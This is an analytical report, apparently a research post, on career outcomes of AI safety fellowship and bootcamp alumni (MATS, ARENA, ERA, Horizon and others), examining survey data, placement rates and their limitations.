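The ratings rose slightly, but most cohorts had fewer than 100 fellows, so a difference of 0.3 could easily be chance. MATS also changed its evaluation forms and many of its mentors. If mentors compare fellows with others they have recently supervised, ratings could stay flat even as fellows got better. The table suggests that quality did not fall sharply as the program grew, but it can't show whether quality rose or fell slightly.

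The share of applicants with a doctorate rose from 20% in summer 2024 to 28% in winter 2026, so the additional applications were not all from beginners. The figure for summer 2026 is only 8%, but the education categories for that cohort add up to just 75%, which suggests that the drop is due to missing data.

ARENA's eighth run was more competitive than its seventh, with more applicants and more academically senior participants, but those participants rated their own skills lower when they arrived. ARENA thinks, plausibly, that this is because many were doctoral researchers from other fields who knew how much they had to learn.

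People in the field also disagree about what makes a better fellow. MATS's leaders have argued that fellows' technical ability has risen steadily. One critic, who has hired in the field, replied that the typical fellow had become worse because many could no longer explain why AI might threaten human survival, even if they were better at machine learning. The critic also warned that as MATS gains prestige, it attracts more people who are good at getting into selective programs, so its acceptance rate could fall while its choices get worse.

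MATS's leaders rejected the claim about fellows' knowledge. They agreed that mentors increasingly wanted people who could carry out experiments, but saw this as an improvement. MATS could test part of the critic's claim by publishing mentors' scores for AI safety knowledge separately for each cohort, instead of averaging them with the other three.

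## Where did MATS alumni go?

MATS estimates that about 80% of its alumni were working in AI safety at the end of 2025. The true share may be somewhat lower, because people who leave the field are less likely to answer surveys and harder to find. There is much less evidence on what kinds of organizations employ alumni, and the one table that appears to give a share for frontier labs can't be right.

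Four of the five sets of figures come from MATS. The fifth comes from Christopher Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, which used LinkedIn profiles to trace people from nine fellowships.

| Date | Method | People covered | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early to mid 2024 | MATS survey | 72 of about 157 alumni of the first four programs | 78% doing alignment research |
| December 2024 | MATS survey and interviews | 18 of the 36 fellows in the spring 2024 extension | 61% full-time in AI safety, 17% without work |
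| Summer 2025 | Clay's profile tracing | 647 people, including 218 MATS fellows | about 80% in AI safety, across all nine fellowships |
| July to September 2025 | MATS survey | 123 alumni | no reliable share |
| Around the end of 2025 | MATS's overall figure | alumni of a program with 446 fellows | about 80% in AI safety or security |

### How many work in AI safety

In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, from the pilot to summer 2023, and 46% replied. About 35 of the 72 respondents (49%) were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and another 21 (29%) were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78%. The others included a postdoc who worked on other subjects and thought about alignment in their spare time.

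These categories describe what people work on, not who employs them. The 49% could include a doctoral student, an intern and a permanent employee at a frontier lab.

The survey was also opt-in, and its 46% response rate implies that about 85 of 157 alumni did not reply. Since 56 respondents worked on alignment, the share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if none of those 85 did, to 90%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but even a moderate difference between the two groups would matter. If nonrespondents were half as likely as respondents to work on alignment, the overall share would be 57%.

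Profile tracing, or looking up what alumni do on LinkedIn and personal websites, can narrow this range because it doesn't depend on people answering. MATS has a list of everyone who took part and can search for each of them. If it found 85% of its alumni and 80% of those worked in AI safety, the share among all alumni would be between 68%, if none of the missing people worked in AI safety, and 83%, if all of them did.

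After the 2024 survey, MATS began looking up where each of its alumni had ended up. Kidd explained in *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies* that the survey data were incomplete but the information was usually public. The overall figure of 80%, which MATS gave when it advertised its summer 2026 program, probably came from that work. If it applies to all 446 fellows, it represents about 357 people, some of whom were still in the extension.

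Clay's tracing of former fellows is a partial check on MATS's own retention rate by someone outside the program. Clay found that about 80% were still in AI safety and noted that this matched MATS's figure. But Clay made the estimate quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and personal judgement to decide which jobs counted, and advised readers to treat it as a rough indication.

Clay could find only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, perhaps a third to a half of all alumni. One reader pointed out that people who have left the field have less reason to mention MATS. Very senior people may also leave it off to avoid unwanted messages, but the reader thought this was less common. If 80% of the 218 MATS fellows were in AI safety, the share of all 446 could be anywhere from 39% to 90%, a range nearly as wide as the 2024 survey's. Tracing gives a precise answer only if it starts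 from a full list of names and finds most of them.

Profiles also leave out details that people can give in a survey. One respondent in 2024 was about to join Anthropic as a "Member of Technical Staff" to do alignment research on Evan Hubinger's team. A reader could not tell from that title whether the work was about safety. Someone who calls themselves an independent researcher online might have a generous grant or no income. Another fellowship can also look like a job, and 15 of the 218 MATS fellows Clay traced had gone on to one.

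The three results near 80% are less independent than they look. The 2024 survey measured alignment research, MATS's later figure covers AI safety and security more broadly, and Clay's covers eight other programs as well as MATS. In all three cases, the people who weren't found or didn't reply are probably less likely to work in the field than those who were counted. A true share of 70% would be consistent with all this evidence, but 90% would be surprising.

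### How many work on capabilities

MATS first reported that five respondents to its 2024 survey (7%) were working to make AI systems more capable, but later corrected this to one (1.4%). Two of the five were outside the survey's scope because they had not finished the program by summer 2023. Another two had replied in September 2024, after MATS had collected the data for its statistics.

MATS still published what the three alumni within the survey's scope had written. One was on Anthropic's pretraining team and another worked on "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic". In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a language model learns from a huge body of text and gains much of its general ability. The third was working with startups meant to improve AI safety at an incubator run by Entrepreneur First, which hardly fits the usual meaning of capabilities work.

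Kidd calculated that including the two late replies would raise the share to 4.1% (3 of 74), but thought this would be misleading because several other alumni had also replied late. Adding late replies from only one category would indeed exaggerate that category's share. But the corrected figure of 1.4% is based on one person, and MATS knew of at least two alumni working on pretraining at one company.

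Survey respondents also classified themselves. Kidd said that alumni on safety teams at frontier labs generally chose "alignment/control", and some also chose "capabilities". Two people doing similar work at the same lab could therefore have given different answers.

MATS's later career records show a larger share of alumni working on capabilities than the 2024 survey did. The ratio of alumni in safety jobs to alumni in capabilities jobs is about eight to one in the records, compared with 56 to one in the survey. If 80% of alumni work in safety, that ratio implies that about 10% work on capabilities.

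Part of the increase may be real, since alumni had more time to change jobs and AI companies were hiring quickly. MATS may also have used a broader definition when it classified people itself. Opt-in bias could also produce this increase, because an alumnus who now makes AI models more powerful may not want to tell a safety program about it, while a LinkedIn profile shows the employer either way.

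Most of that 10% may not be at frontier labs. Clay estimated that about 30 people in the nine-fellowship dataset, or 4.5%, worked at frontier labs outside teams explicitly devoted to safety. This figure is not specific to MATS and depends on whether people listed their team on their profiles.

### Labs, universities and government

The most detailed breakdown covers the group that finished the spring 2024 extension. MATS contacted them about five months later, and 18 of the 36 took part in the follow-up. Its published percentages are all consistent with a total of 18 people, so each person accounts for almost six percentage points.

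| Situation in December 2024 | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Independent research | 33% | 6 |
| PhD | 22% | 4 |
| No work | 17% | 3 |
| Technical AI safety organisation | 6% | 1 |
| Building skills in industry, outside AI safety | 6% | 1 |
| Others | 17% | 3 |

The last row is what remains after subtracting the categories MATS listed. It probably includes the co-founder of a new organisation, Decode Research, and someone who had taken a non-safety technical job at a frontier lab. MATS also wrote that about 17% had found work at "established orgs", which would be three people. That would fit the table if MATS counted the one person at the safety organisation, the one in industry and the one at the frontier lab.

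Eleven of the 18 worked full-time on AI safety, and another four did some safety-related work. The full-time share among all 36 could be from 31% to 81%.

Many of these fellows wanted to work at a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join one and succeeded. Sixteen fellows, most of them from the London office, had described their plans at the end of the extension, and almost all ranked joining an existing organisation first or second. They worried that top labs wanted three to five years of engineering experience, and those from outside the United States also worried about visas and moving.

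Mentors of the same winter 2024 cohort thought 41% of the fellows they evaluated could get a job offer from an AI safety team within a year, according to MATS's review. About nine months after the main program, only one of the 18 was at a technical safety organisation.

The mentors may still have been right despite these figures, because they were judging what fellows could do, and some fellows preferred a PhD or their own research. The follow-up left out anyone who skipped the extension to take a job straight after the main program, and those may have been the fellows employers wanted most. Fellows who spent four months finishing a paper also had less time to apply for jobs. At least one person MATS quoted in its account of the extension, Sara Price, has worked at Anthropic, so either the 18 did not include every success or some came later.

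MATS's survey in the third quarter of 2025 had 123 respondents, about 28% of the 446 fellows. MATS published results for the 106 whose latest cohort was summer 2023 or later. The column headed "frontier lab" averages 81%, weighted by the number of people in each cohort, which at first seems to show a complete change.

The "frontier lab" figure cannot be the share of alumni employed at frontier labs. The "AI safety org" column averages 95%, so at least three-quarters of respondents would have to be in both categories. All 18 respondents in the extension that followed the summer 2025 program are listed under "frontier lab", although they had only just finished the main program and MATS was still supporting their research.

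The commentary beside the table also contradicts it. The commentary gives the share working at an AI safety nonprofit or company as 50% to more than 80%, depending on the cohort, but the "AI safety org" column never falls below 83%. The "frontier lab" column starts at 50%, which fits the commentary better, so the columns may be mislabeled. Missing answers can't explain the high numbers, because MATS counted a blank as a "no".

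Even with correct headings, the survey would be a poor guide to all alumni, because MATS describes it as skewed towards engaged and successful people and treats it as an upper limit. Taken at face value, the "frontier lab" column would mean that labs employ four in five alumni, but no other data come close to that.

The evidence on universities is a little better. Four of the 18 people in the December 2024 follow-up were doing PhDs, and MATS found that fellows who planned an academic career were more likely to achieve their plan than those who planned to join a lab. Two got their first choice by starting or continuing a doctorate. Many respondents to the earlier survey were also pursuing academic careers. One had started graduate school at Oxford and was continuing research from MATS, and another had returned to a PhD at Imperial College London with a project idea from the program.

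Many of the alumni doing PhDs research alignment, so studying at a university and working in AI safety overlap. But a PhD started before MATS is weak evidence that the program moved someone into the field, and neither survey separates alumni who began a PhD after the program from those who returned to one.

There are only scattered reports of alumni working in government. Kidd wrote that several worked at the British government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, and that 87% of alumni were interested in working at such an institute. That figure is weak evidence of placements, since getting a government job is much harder than being interested in one. One respondent to the 2024 survey worked on AI policy in the US government and wanted to stay. Others were considering a move into governance because they thought it lacked people with technical knowledge.

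The Cognitive Revolution introduced its interview with Kidd by saying that MATS has alumni at nearly every AI safety organisation. This shows how widely alumni have spread, but not where most of them work, because it could be true even if most organisations had only one or two alumni.

### Independent research and unemployment

In 2024, many MATS alumni in AI safety worked independently rather than for an employer. Of the 56 survey respondents doing alignment research, 21 (38%) were independent. Independent researchers usually rely on short grants. In the December 2024 follow-up, independent research was the largest category.

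Some alumni chose to do independent research. One respondent had about ten project ideas and planned to start with the quickest. Others did it to stay in the field while looking for a job. One had applied for AI safety positions for years and found short-term grants too stressful. Another called independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome" and relied on connections from MATS. In the extension group, most of those considering independent research worried about its stability.

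In the 2024 survey, 54% of respondents had applied for a job since MATS and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer. If the people who gave no details did equally well, about a third of all respondents had found a job this way. When MATS asked respondents what support they would value, 39% wanted job recommendations and 46% wanted introductions to research collaborators.

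Three of the 18 people in the December 2024 follow-up had no paid work, in AI safety or any other field. MATS counted any paid position as employment, including one at a university or in another program. It said people often ended up without work because they had no backup plan, lacked technical skills or struggled to move from a supervised program into industry. MATS considered this a partial failure of its support for people leaving the program, and planned more career coaching and earlier help for fellows at risk.

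Three people are too few to give a reliable unemployment rate, but they show a weakness in headline placement figures. Someone without a job can keep doing alignment research and may tick "conducting alignment research independently" on a survey, so the 78% from 2024 could include people with no income.

There is weak evidence that employment has since become more common. By summer 2025, most of the people in Clay's dataset who worked in AI safety were in the nonprofit sector, which suggests that more of them had employers than worked alone. But this result covers all nine fellowships, several of which train people for policy work, where think tanks and other nonprofits are the usual employers.

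The 2025 survey also asked about funding received after MATS. Based on the published percentages, 33 of the 43 respondents from the 2023 and 2024 cohorts had received some, compared with 16 of the 63 from 2025. The 2025 fellows had much less time to apply for grants, and many were still in the extension, so the lower share may not mean that more of them had salaries.

Funding for the extension also changed. In spring 2024, fellows had to find their own money for it, generally from Open Philanthropy or the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants in the field. By 2026, MATS was paying for it. A fellow who would once have reported an outside grant might now report none while doing the same work. The figures may also contain errors, since they come from the same table as the "frontier lab" column.

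Surveying the same alumni one, two and three years after the program would be a better test. The 2024 survey mixed people who had finished more than two years earlier with others who had finished within the past year. If alumni usually do independent research first and find jobs later, a fast-growing program will always have many recent graduates without employers, even if nearly all of them eventually find jobs.

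### Founders

MATS reported at the end of 2025 that about 10% of its alumni had co-founded AI safety startups. If the figure covers all 446 fellows, that is about 45 people. MATS named six of the organisations: Apollo Research, Timaeus, Simplex, Leap Labs, Theorem and Workshop Labs. Respondents to the 2024 survey also mentioned founding Cadenza Labs and PRISM Eval.

The alumni startups Apollo Research and Timaeus began as nonprofits. Apollo tests advanced models for dangerous behaviour, especially deception, and Timaeus studies how structure develops inside a model during training. Two other alumni startups, Theorem and Atla, went through Y Combinator, which invests in new businesses and helps them grow.

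According to an archived MATS profile, Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, had completed a PhD in machine learning and done independent alignment research before joining the program. In the winter 2022–23 cohort, Hobbhahn worked under Evan Hubinger and published several pieces on interpretability.

Kidd told Haimes that alumni do well as founders partly because they leave with references from leading researchers. Funders in this field often rely on those researchers for advice. An alumnus with a good reference and a credible piece of work can get three to six months of initial funding, build a first version of the project and then ask for more. Kidd thought founders without such connections faced a harder problem because, unlike academic researchers, they have no standard route.

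This explanation is plausible, but it comes from the head of the program, and MATS also selects people who were likely to do well anyway. Mentors of the winter 2024 cohort thought that 16% of the fellows they evaluated could found a new AI safety organisation within a year. Of the 18 people MATS followed up that December, one (about 6%) had done so, but many people who could start an organisation would rather join one.

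The 10% is a share of people, so three alumni who start a company together count three times. It also includes anyone who has ever co-founded a startup, even if they no longer work there, and founders of a two-person project count the same as founders of an organisation with dozens of staff.

Founders can also affect the other placement figures by hiring later alumni. An alumnus who joins Apollo, which an earlier alumnus helped to start, counts towards the 80% working in AI safety. Ten successful founders could therefore create more jobs for later cohorts than there are alumni who go into capabilities work, but MATS has not published how many alumni work for organisations that other alumni founded.

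## Where did graduates of ARENA and other technical programs go?

Few people find an AI safety job while they are at ARENA. Across five runs between September 2024 and June 2026, 22 of its 143 participants had a confirmed full-time position on the last day, and at least 11 of those 22 already had it when the course began. Most of the others were applying for jobs or planning to, but ARENA's reports don't cover what happened to them afterward. The figures for LASR Labs, ERA and SPAR are even more limited. Clay's collection of LinkedIn profiles is the broadest evidence, but it shows how people move between programs better than where they end up.

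### ARENA's record

On the last day of each run, ARENA asks participants about their jobs and plans. It counts a position as confirmed if the position starts within four months.

| Run | Participants | Confirmed position | In a hiring process | Applying | Planning to apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 (autumn 2024) | 33 | 4 | not stated | 24, including those planning to | – |
| 5.0 (spring 2025) | 28 | 8 | not stated | 13 | 6 |
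| 6.0 (autumn 2025) | 27 | 4 | at least 2 | 15 | 8 |
| 7.0 (January–February 2026) | 29 | none reported | 4 | 14 | 11 |
| 8.0 (May–June 2026) | 26 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 5 |

The categories overlap in some runs. In autumn 2025, for example, ARENA counted 23 people who were applying or planning to apply, and they must have included one of the four with a confirmed position. For the following run, ARENA gives this number as 25 in one place and 24 in another. The difference may be one participant who worked part-time on alignment and did not want to go full-time.

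The summer 2026 figures are the clearest because each of the 26 participants appears in exactly one category. The one person missing from the table wanted to work on the overlap between AI safety and biosecurity. All six people with confirmed jobs had them before the course began, so nobody left with a new full-time job. ARENA says two of the six hiring processes came about because the participants were in its London office. It calls these two "counterfactual placements", which is premature because neither person had a confirmed job at the time.

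The number of confirmed positions depends heavily on whom ARENA admits. For spring 2025, ARENA deliberately chose more experienced people, and eight of the 28 were already alignment researchers. Eight had confirmed positions, mainly as research scientists or doctoral students. Most of the people with positions already had their offers when they arrived and came to learn skills they would need. Summer 2026 was similar: eight people came from AI safety jobs or fellowships, and six had job offers. The January–February 2026 run had more software engineers who wanted to change careers. It had three safety researchers and no reported jobs.

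The higher counts in spring 2025 and summer 2026 mostly show that more participants already had somewhere to go, so they aren't evidence that ARENA got better at placing people. Participants' enjoyment is not a guide to job outcomes either. The run with no reported jobs had the highest average enjoyment rating, 9.7 out of 10, compared with 8.8 for the summer run that followed it.

At most 11 of the 143 participants (8%) secured a full-time position during the course: four in autumn 2024, three in spring 2025 and four in autumn 2025. The true number may be lower, because ARENA does not say when participants in the two autumn runs got their offers, and its autumn 2025 count includes people continuing in a position they already had. One other participant in autumn 2025 found a part-time role through the course.

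A figure of 8% or less is not surprising for a bootcamp. Hiring often takes longer than five weeks, and ARENA's careers talks come in the final week. Many participants also need another program to compete for a research job, and ARENA's published results have no separate category for people who go on to MATS or LASR Labs.

### The limits of a last-day survey

ARENA surveys participants while they are still on site, and all of them responded in both 2026 runs. Its surveys therefore avoid the missing replies that make the figures from MATS's alumni surveys uncertain.

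A last-day survey is also a reasonable way to find out whether participants have changed their minds. In summer 2026, their average confidence that AI safety was the right field for them rose from 7.4 to 8.7 out of 10, and 18 of the 26 said their career goals had shifted at least partly. In autumn 2024, the average rose from 7.7 to 8.2, but two participants became less sure. ARENA considers that loss of confidence useful too, because someone who learns in five weeks that the work doesn't suit them avoids spending longer on it. One reader objected that an all-expenses-paid course is an expensive way to find out when a weekend hackathon might be enough.

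The surveys are much weaker evidence about careers. Across the five runs, about 114 of the 143 participants (80%) were applying, planning to apply or in a hiring process, and the surveys don't show how many of them found jobs. If half of this group found AI safety jobs, about 55% of all participants ended up in the field, compared with about 31% if only a fifth did.

Stated plans are also a poor substitute for data on later outcomes. Participants had just spent five weeks among AI safety researchers, and they were answering questions from the organisation that had paid for their travel and housing. Saying that they planned to apply for jobs did not commit them to doing so. ARENA also wrote after the January run that the job market "remains highly competitive".

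Little information is available on what ARENA graduates did later. About a year after the first run, an organiser reported that all five full-time participants had gone on to promising things, including internships at an academic AI safety centre, a job in interpretability and a place at MATS. Liza Tennant, a doctoral student who took part in spring 2025, returned as a speaker that autumn, by then a researcher at Google DeepMind. ARENA also arranges conversations between participants and alumni who work in AI safety. Its staff have looked at what happened to applicants close to the admissions threshold, but have not published the figures.

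Tracing all 143 people would not be hard, because ARENA has their names and since spring 2025 has given participants a certificate to put on LinkedIn. Those who took part in autumn 2024 and spring 2025 have had more than a year to find work. A table of what each of them was doing 12 months after the course would be more useful than another set of surveys taken on the last day.

### LASR Labs, ERA, SPAR and Astra

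In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, audited what 17 programs had published about their results. Thomas-Walters used AI to find the figures, then checked each one against the program's own page. Only two programs gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and only two published caveats alongside their main figure. MATS and ARENA, which publish detailed reports, gave more modest results than some programs that don't publish such reports.

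According to Thomas-Walters, LASR Labs claims in its recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, but it has not published a report to support this. "Gone on to work" could include someone who spent three months in the field and then left. LASR's cohorts have 12 to 16 fellows, so one person's career changes a single cohort's result by six to eight percentage points. The claim may well be true, since LASR chooses people who can already do research, but nobody outside LASR can check it.

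In *Alumni outcomes*, the ERA fellowship says it has supported more than 200 fellows and names 27 alumni who work on reducing risks from advanced AI. These figures are not enough to calculate a placement rate. Of the 27, four are at GovAI and three are at the British government's AI Security Institute. Others are at technical organisations such as Apollo Research and Timaeus. None is listed at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI.

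The list shows that some ERA alumni have reached respected organisations. But it covers fewer than 14% of fellows, and ERA chose whom to include, so the share of all fellows who have done so could be almost anything. The list is also partly out of date: it places one alumna at GovAI who, according to a profile on the same page, now works on AI governance at Microsoft.

In what it called a "shallow retrospective", Kairos, which runs SPAR, found around 80 people who had moved into full-time roles at core AI safety organisations after taking part in its programs. The figure comes without a total number of participants, and it also includes people from Pathfinder, Kairos's program for student group organisers. Thomas-Walters describes the retrospective as having looked at around 80 people, which makes 80 sound like the sample size, but it is the number who moved into these roles.

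Eighty is small compared with SPAR's recent intake, since Kairos expected to accept well over 500 participants in a single round in 2026. But that may be a poor comparison, because SPAR had grown fivefold, so a large part of its participants joined recently, and many people choose a part-time remote program because they are still studying. The count also leaves out anyone Kairos failed to find and anyone doing AI safety research as a doctoral student, so it is best read as a minimum.

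Astra was among the 17 programs in the audit, but Thomas-Walters quotes no placement figure for it. BlueDot said that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months", but did not define an impactful role or say how many graduates it had counted. If the 25% covered everyone who finished, it would be remarkable for a course that can take as little as a week.

In response to the audit, the bootcamp organiser ML4Good published an impact assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. ML4Good said the assessment included a response rate, an attempt to estimate what non-respondents were doing, and the full cost of each successful outcome.

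### Clay's dataset

*Where do AI safety fellows go?* covers 647 LinkedIn profiles from nine fellowships, all of which Clay considered advanced enough to lead straight to a job. The sample includes people who were still on a fellowship at the time. It is not purely technical, since GovAI, Talos and IAPS (the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy) train people for policy work and Tarbell trains journalists.

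| Fellowship | People | Did another fellowship earlier | Did another fellowship later |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 33 (15.1%) | 15 (6.9%) |
| GovAI | 118 | 15 (12.7%) | 12 (10.2%) |
| ERA | 84 | 8 (9.5%) | 17 (20.2%) |
| Pivotal | 67 | 8 (11.9%) | 10 (14.9%) |
| Talos | 62 | 11 (17.7%) | 12 (19.4%) |
| Apart | 52 | 6 (11.5%) | 9 (17.3%) |
| PIBBSS | 31 | 5 (16.1%) | 3 (9.7%) |
| Tarbell | 21 | 1 (4.8%) | 0 |
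| IAPS | 12 | 4 (33.3%) | 0 |
| All | 647 | 80 (12.4%) | 72 (11.1%) |

In total, 139 people (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Of these, 80 had done one earlier and 72 had done one later, so about 13 had done both. Clay was surprised that only one in eight had an earlier fellowship, and concluded that the programs mostly recruit from outside the existing pool of fellows. The true share is probably higher, because people often leave less prestigious programs off their profiles once they have done a better-known one.

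The clearest difference is between ERA and MATS. ERA fellows were about twice as likely to do another fellowship afterwards as to have done one before, while the reverse was true for MATS fellows. Clay suggests that ERA is a feeder for other fellowships, and that people tend to reach MATS later because it is among the most prestigious.

Prestige is probably only part of the reason. Most of the recent MATS fellows stay for the extension, which Clay's method does not count as another fellowship. A MATS fellow can therefore train for more than a year and count as having done one fellowship, while someone who does ten weeks at ERA and three months at GovAI counts as having done two.

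Clay also counted links between pairs of programs, in either direction. On the technical side, MATS had 13 links with SPAR, nine with AI Safety Camp and seven with ARENA. GovAI had 13 with ERA, nine with IAPS and seven with Talos. Clay found about half as many GovAI fellows as MATS fellows, so GovAI had about twice as many links with its main partners relative to its size. The next highest counts were six between MATS and ERA and five between Apart and SPAR.

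These counts show gaps in the dataset. Clay found nine links between GovAI and IAPS, but only four of the 12 IAPS fellows in the table had done any other fellowship. Several GovAI fellows probably mentioned IAPS on their profiles but weren't in the IAPS sample. If so, the percentages for the smallest programs mean very little.

It is less certain what the 647 people were doing by summer 2025 than which fellowships they had done. Clay estimated that about 80% were in AI safety and that most of those were at nonprofits, which would mean that more than 40% of the whole sample worked at AI safety nonprofits. Clay didn't give an exact nonprofit share or a retention rate for each program, so we can't tell whether Pivotal's fellows did better than ERA's.

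Clay had no formal definition of AI safety work and admitted to "eyeballing it a bit". Two readers were surprised that the rate was so high. Including people currently in AI safety fellowships may have raised the rate, since they are easy to count as working in AI safety.

When a reader asked for a breakdown by lab and by role, Clay estimated that around 30 people (4.5%) worked at frontier labs outside safety teams, without giving either breakdown. The 30 could include lawyers, product managers and policy staff as well as people who make models more capable. If Clay counted none of them as working in AI safety, they would be nearly a quarter of the roughly 130 people outside the field. Clay doesn't give the number on the labs' safety teams, so the total number of fellows at the labs is unclear. Clay offers the raw data on request, and someone with access could find the missing number by checking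 job titles.

### Is a second fellowship a waste?

Clay thought it inefficient that more than 10% of people did another fellowship after one that was supposed to prepare them for a job. The sample included 72 such people, which suggests roughly 150 to 220 across all alumni if the sample covers a third to a half of them. Each took a place that could have gone to someone new, in programs that reject about 95% of applicants.

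Several readers disagreed. One described a fellowship as a way to pay for and supervise a career change, which might take three months for some people and six for others. Another said that about 10% of each MATS cohort had done MATS before (MATS's alumni totals imply 7% of places), and compared repeat fellowships to students taking several internships before graduating. A third had found as an applicant that MATS and GovAI expected more knowledge of the field than Pivotal, ERA or Talos. If that is right, moving from ERA to GovAI is a step up, and Clay was wrong to treat the nine programs as roughly equal in seniority.

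Two three-month fellowships together take less time than MATS with its extension, and much less than a doctorate, so length alone is a weak objection to doing both. Changing mentors can also help someone whose first topic doesn't suit them. ERA's figures fit this view, since a program that accepts people at any career stage should send more of them on to further training.

A more serious worry is that people repeat fellowships because they cannot find jobs. One reader wondered how many return mainly for the money and would be better off with a grant, which would support their research without taking up a mentor's time. Clay's data cannot answer this because they do not show whether people applied for jobs between fellowships. Jobs are likely to become harder to find. Weronika Żurek, whose review of the field's hiring needs Thomas-Walters cites, estimated that research programs would produce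 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, presumably including those from part-time programs such as SPAR. At its recent growth rate, the field adds fewer than 300 jobs a year.

Clay's 72 people could provide a first test of whether a second fellowship is worthwhile. If most of them moved into AI safety jobs within a year of their second fellowship, the extra months probably helped. If many did a third or left the field, the programs were supporting people whom employers did not have jobs for.

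## How many graduates entered government, policy organisations or universities?

Only a few graduates of these programs are known to work in government. Horizon and Talos report that most of their alumni work in policy, but they don't separate government jobs from jobs at think tanks and other nonprofits. Where programs name their graduates, far more work at nonprofits than in government. Graduates also go to universities, and many participants come from them, but none of the programs reports how many people started a PhD after finishing.

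### Two ways into government

Horizon offers placements in federal agencies, Congress and Washington think tanks, though junior fellows can go only to think tanks, according to its call for the 2027 cohort, published in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Fellows train part-time for about three months, then look for a host with Horizon's help. The host directs their work and Horizon pays them: $78,000 a year for junior fellows, $130,000 for fellows and at least $190,000 for senior fellows, plus $17,000 in place of benefits. Placements last 6 months for junior fellows and 12 for the others, with the possibility of a second term. A Horizon fellow in a Senate office therefore works in government without a permanent job there.

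GovAI, IAPS and ERA train people who then apply for jobs themselves. GovAI's fellowships last three months, and its London fellows received £12,000 in summer 2026, according to GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track*. Talos fellows spend eight weeks in a reading group and a week in Brussels, and Talos then places the strongest in paid roles for up to six months.

| Program | Size | Funded placement | Outcomes the program reports |
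|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | more than 80 placed since 2022, plus 35 in 2026 | agencies, Congress or think tanks | over 90% of alumni in policy and government (July 2026) |
| Talos | about 50 a year | mostly think tanks | 58 of 83 alumni in AI policy or safety roles (2022–2025) |
| GovAI | 36 in London, winter 2026; 16 in Washington, summer 2026 | none | types of employer, no numbers |
| IAPS | 12 in 2024 | none | next steps of all 12 |
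| ERA | more than 200 in total, including technical fellows | none | 27 selected alumni |

### How many Horizon fellows stay in government?

Horizon finds a host for almost everyone it trains. Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026), a job advertisement from January, gave a placement rate of 100%, and the July call gave "nearly 100%". But Horizon pays these people's salaries, so the rates aren't evidence that the same offices would have hired them without that support.

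The retention figure of over 90% is more useful because it covers full-time jobs after the fellowship. Horizon gave the same figure a year earlier, when it had "dozens of alumni". However, a fellow who joins the staff of the think tank where they spent their fellowship year counts the same as one who becomes a federal official. If Horizon had 80 alumni, at least 73 would be in policy or government, but the figure would be the same whether 10 or 60 of them worked in government. Some fellows also work on biotechnology, so not all of these jobs concern AI.

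*Getting your foot in the door* (2025), a Harvard People Lab study of a public-service fellowship outside AI, reported separate results for holding a government job, holding any job and enrolling in a graduate program. Horizon could publish a similar breakdown, since it knows who its alumni are.

The best outside count is in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, which found nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. It also reports that many fellows get full-time offers from their host office or elsewhere in government. This suggests that placements lead to permanent jobs, although the Examiner had reason to emphasise this in an article about Horizon's influence. Fifteen people is a small group even by the standards of Congress's technology fellowships. TechCongress,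 which covers technology policy in general, placed 15 people in 2026 alone, according to its *Where They're Serving*.

### Talos, GovAI and IAPS

Talos Network's figure of 70% comes from its appeal for donations, *Support Talos AI policy placements*. The 58 successful alumni, out of 83, include people at the European Commission, Britain's AI Security Institute and more than a dozen think tanks, but Talos does not give a number for each. The same appeal mentions an alumni network of more than 100 people. Talos may have left out recent graduates who had not had time to find work, which would be reasonable. If it should have counted the whole network, the share would be below 58%.

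Talos names 13 organisations that have hosted placements. One, the OECD's AI policy observatory, is part of an intergovernmental body, and the rest are think tanks and nonprofits. Talos attributes this to getting most of its money from Coefficient Giving, because some European institutions cannot or will not accept staff whose pay comes entirely from one American donor. It wanted €200,000 from other donors for placements in European government, enough for ten six-month placements at its stated cost of €20,000 each. Talos said it was still testing whether the source of funding matters to these institutions, and did not know whether government placements do more good than think-tank ones.

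GovAI's figures show how many fellows took part, but not where they went afterwards. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) presents 36 fellows, and its *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) presents 16. GovAI also lists the White House science office, the National Security Council, the Senate and the EU AI Office among places where its "alumni, affiliates, and staff" have worked. That list could include someone who left the White House to join GovAI's staff, so it cannot show how many fellows went into government.

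The most complete record is also the smallest. IAPS described what each of its 12 fellows from 2024 did next:

- Seven went to policy nonprofits and think tanks, including three who joined The Future Society.
- One joined Microsoft's responsible AI team.
- Two were advising government bodies, one as a contractor at the US cybersecurity agency CISA and one at Britain's technology department.
- One continued at the United Nations disarmament office.
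- One planned to look for a job in British AI policy.

None of the 12 fellows had clearly moved into a new government job. IAPS published the list only a few months after the fellowship, so some may have entered government since. All three who joined The Future Society had worked on its projects as fellows, which suggests that working with an employer can lead to a job there even without a formal placement scheme.

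Of the 27 selected alumni on ERA's list, four are at government AI institutes and 11 are at policy organisations such as GovAI, RAND and the Institute for Law & AI.

### Graduates at the British and American AI institutes

Graduates mention the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) more than any other government employer. ERA names three alumni there: Alexander Davies, Jai Patel and Tom Reed. Pivotal Research also lists it among its alumni's employers but doesn't say how many work there, and Kidd has written that several MATS alumni do. There is no combined count, and some of these people may have done more than one program.

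UK AISI has few jobs to offer. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put its staff at roughly 100, while UK AISI's *About* page lists more than 100 technical staff alone and funding of £66 million a year.

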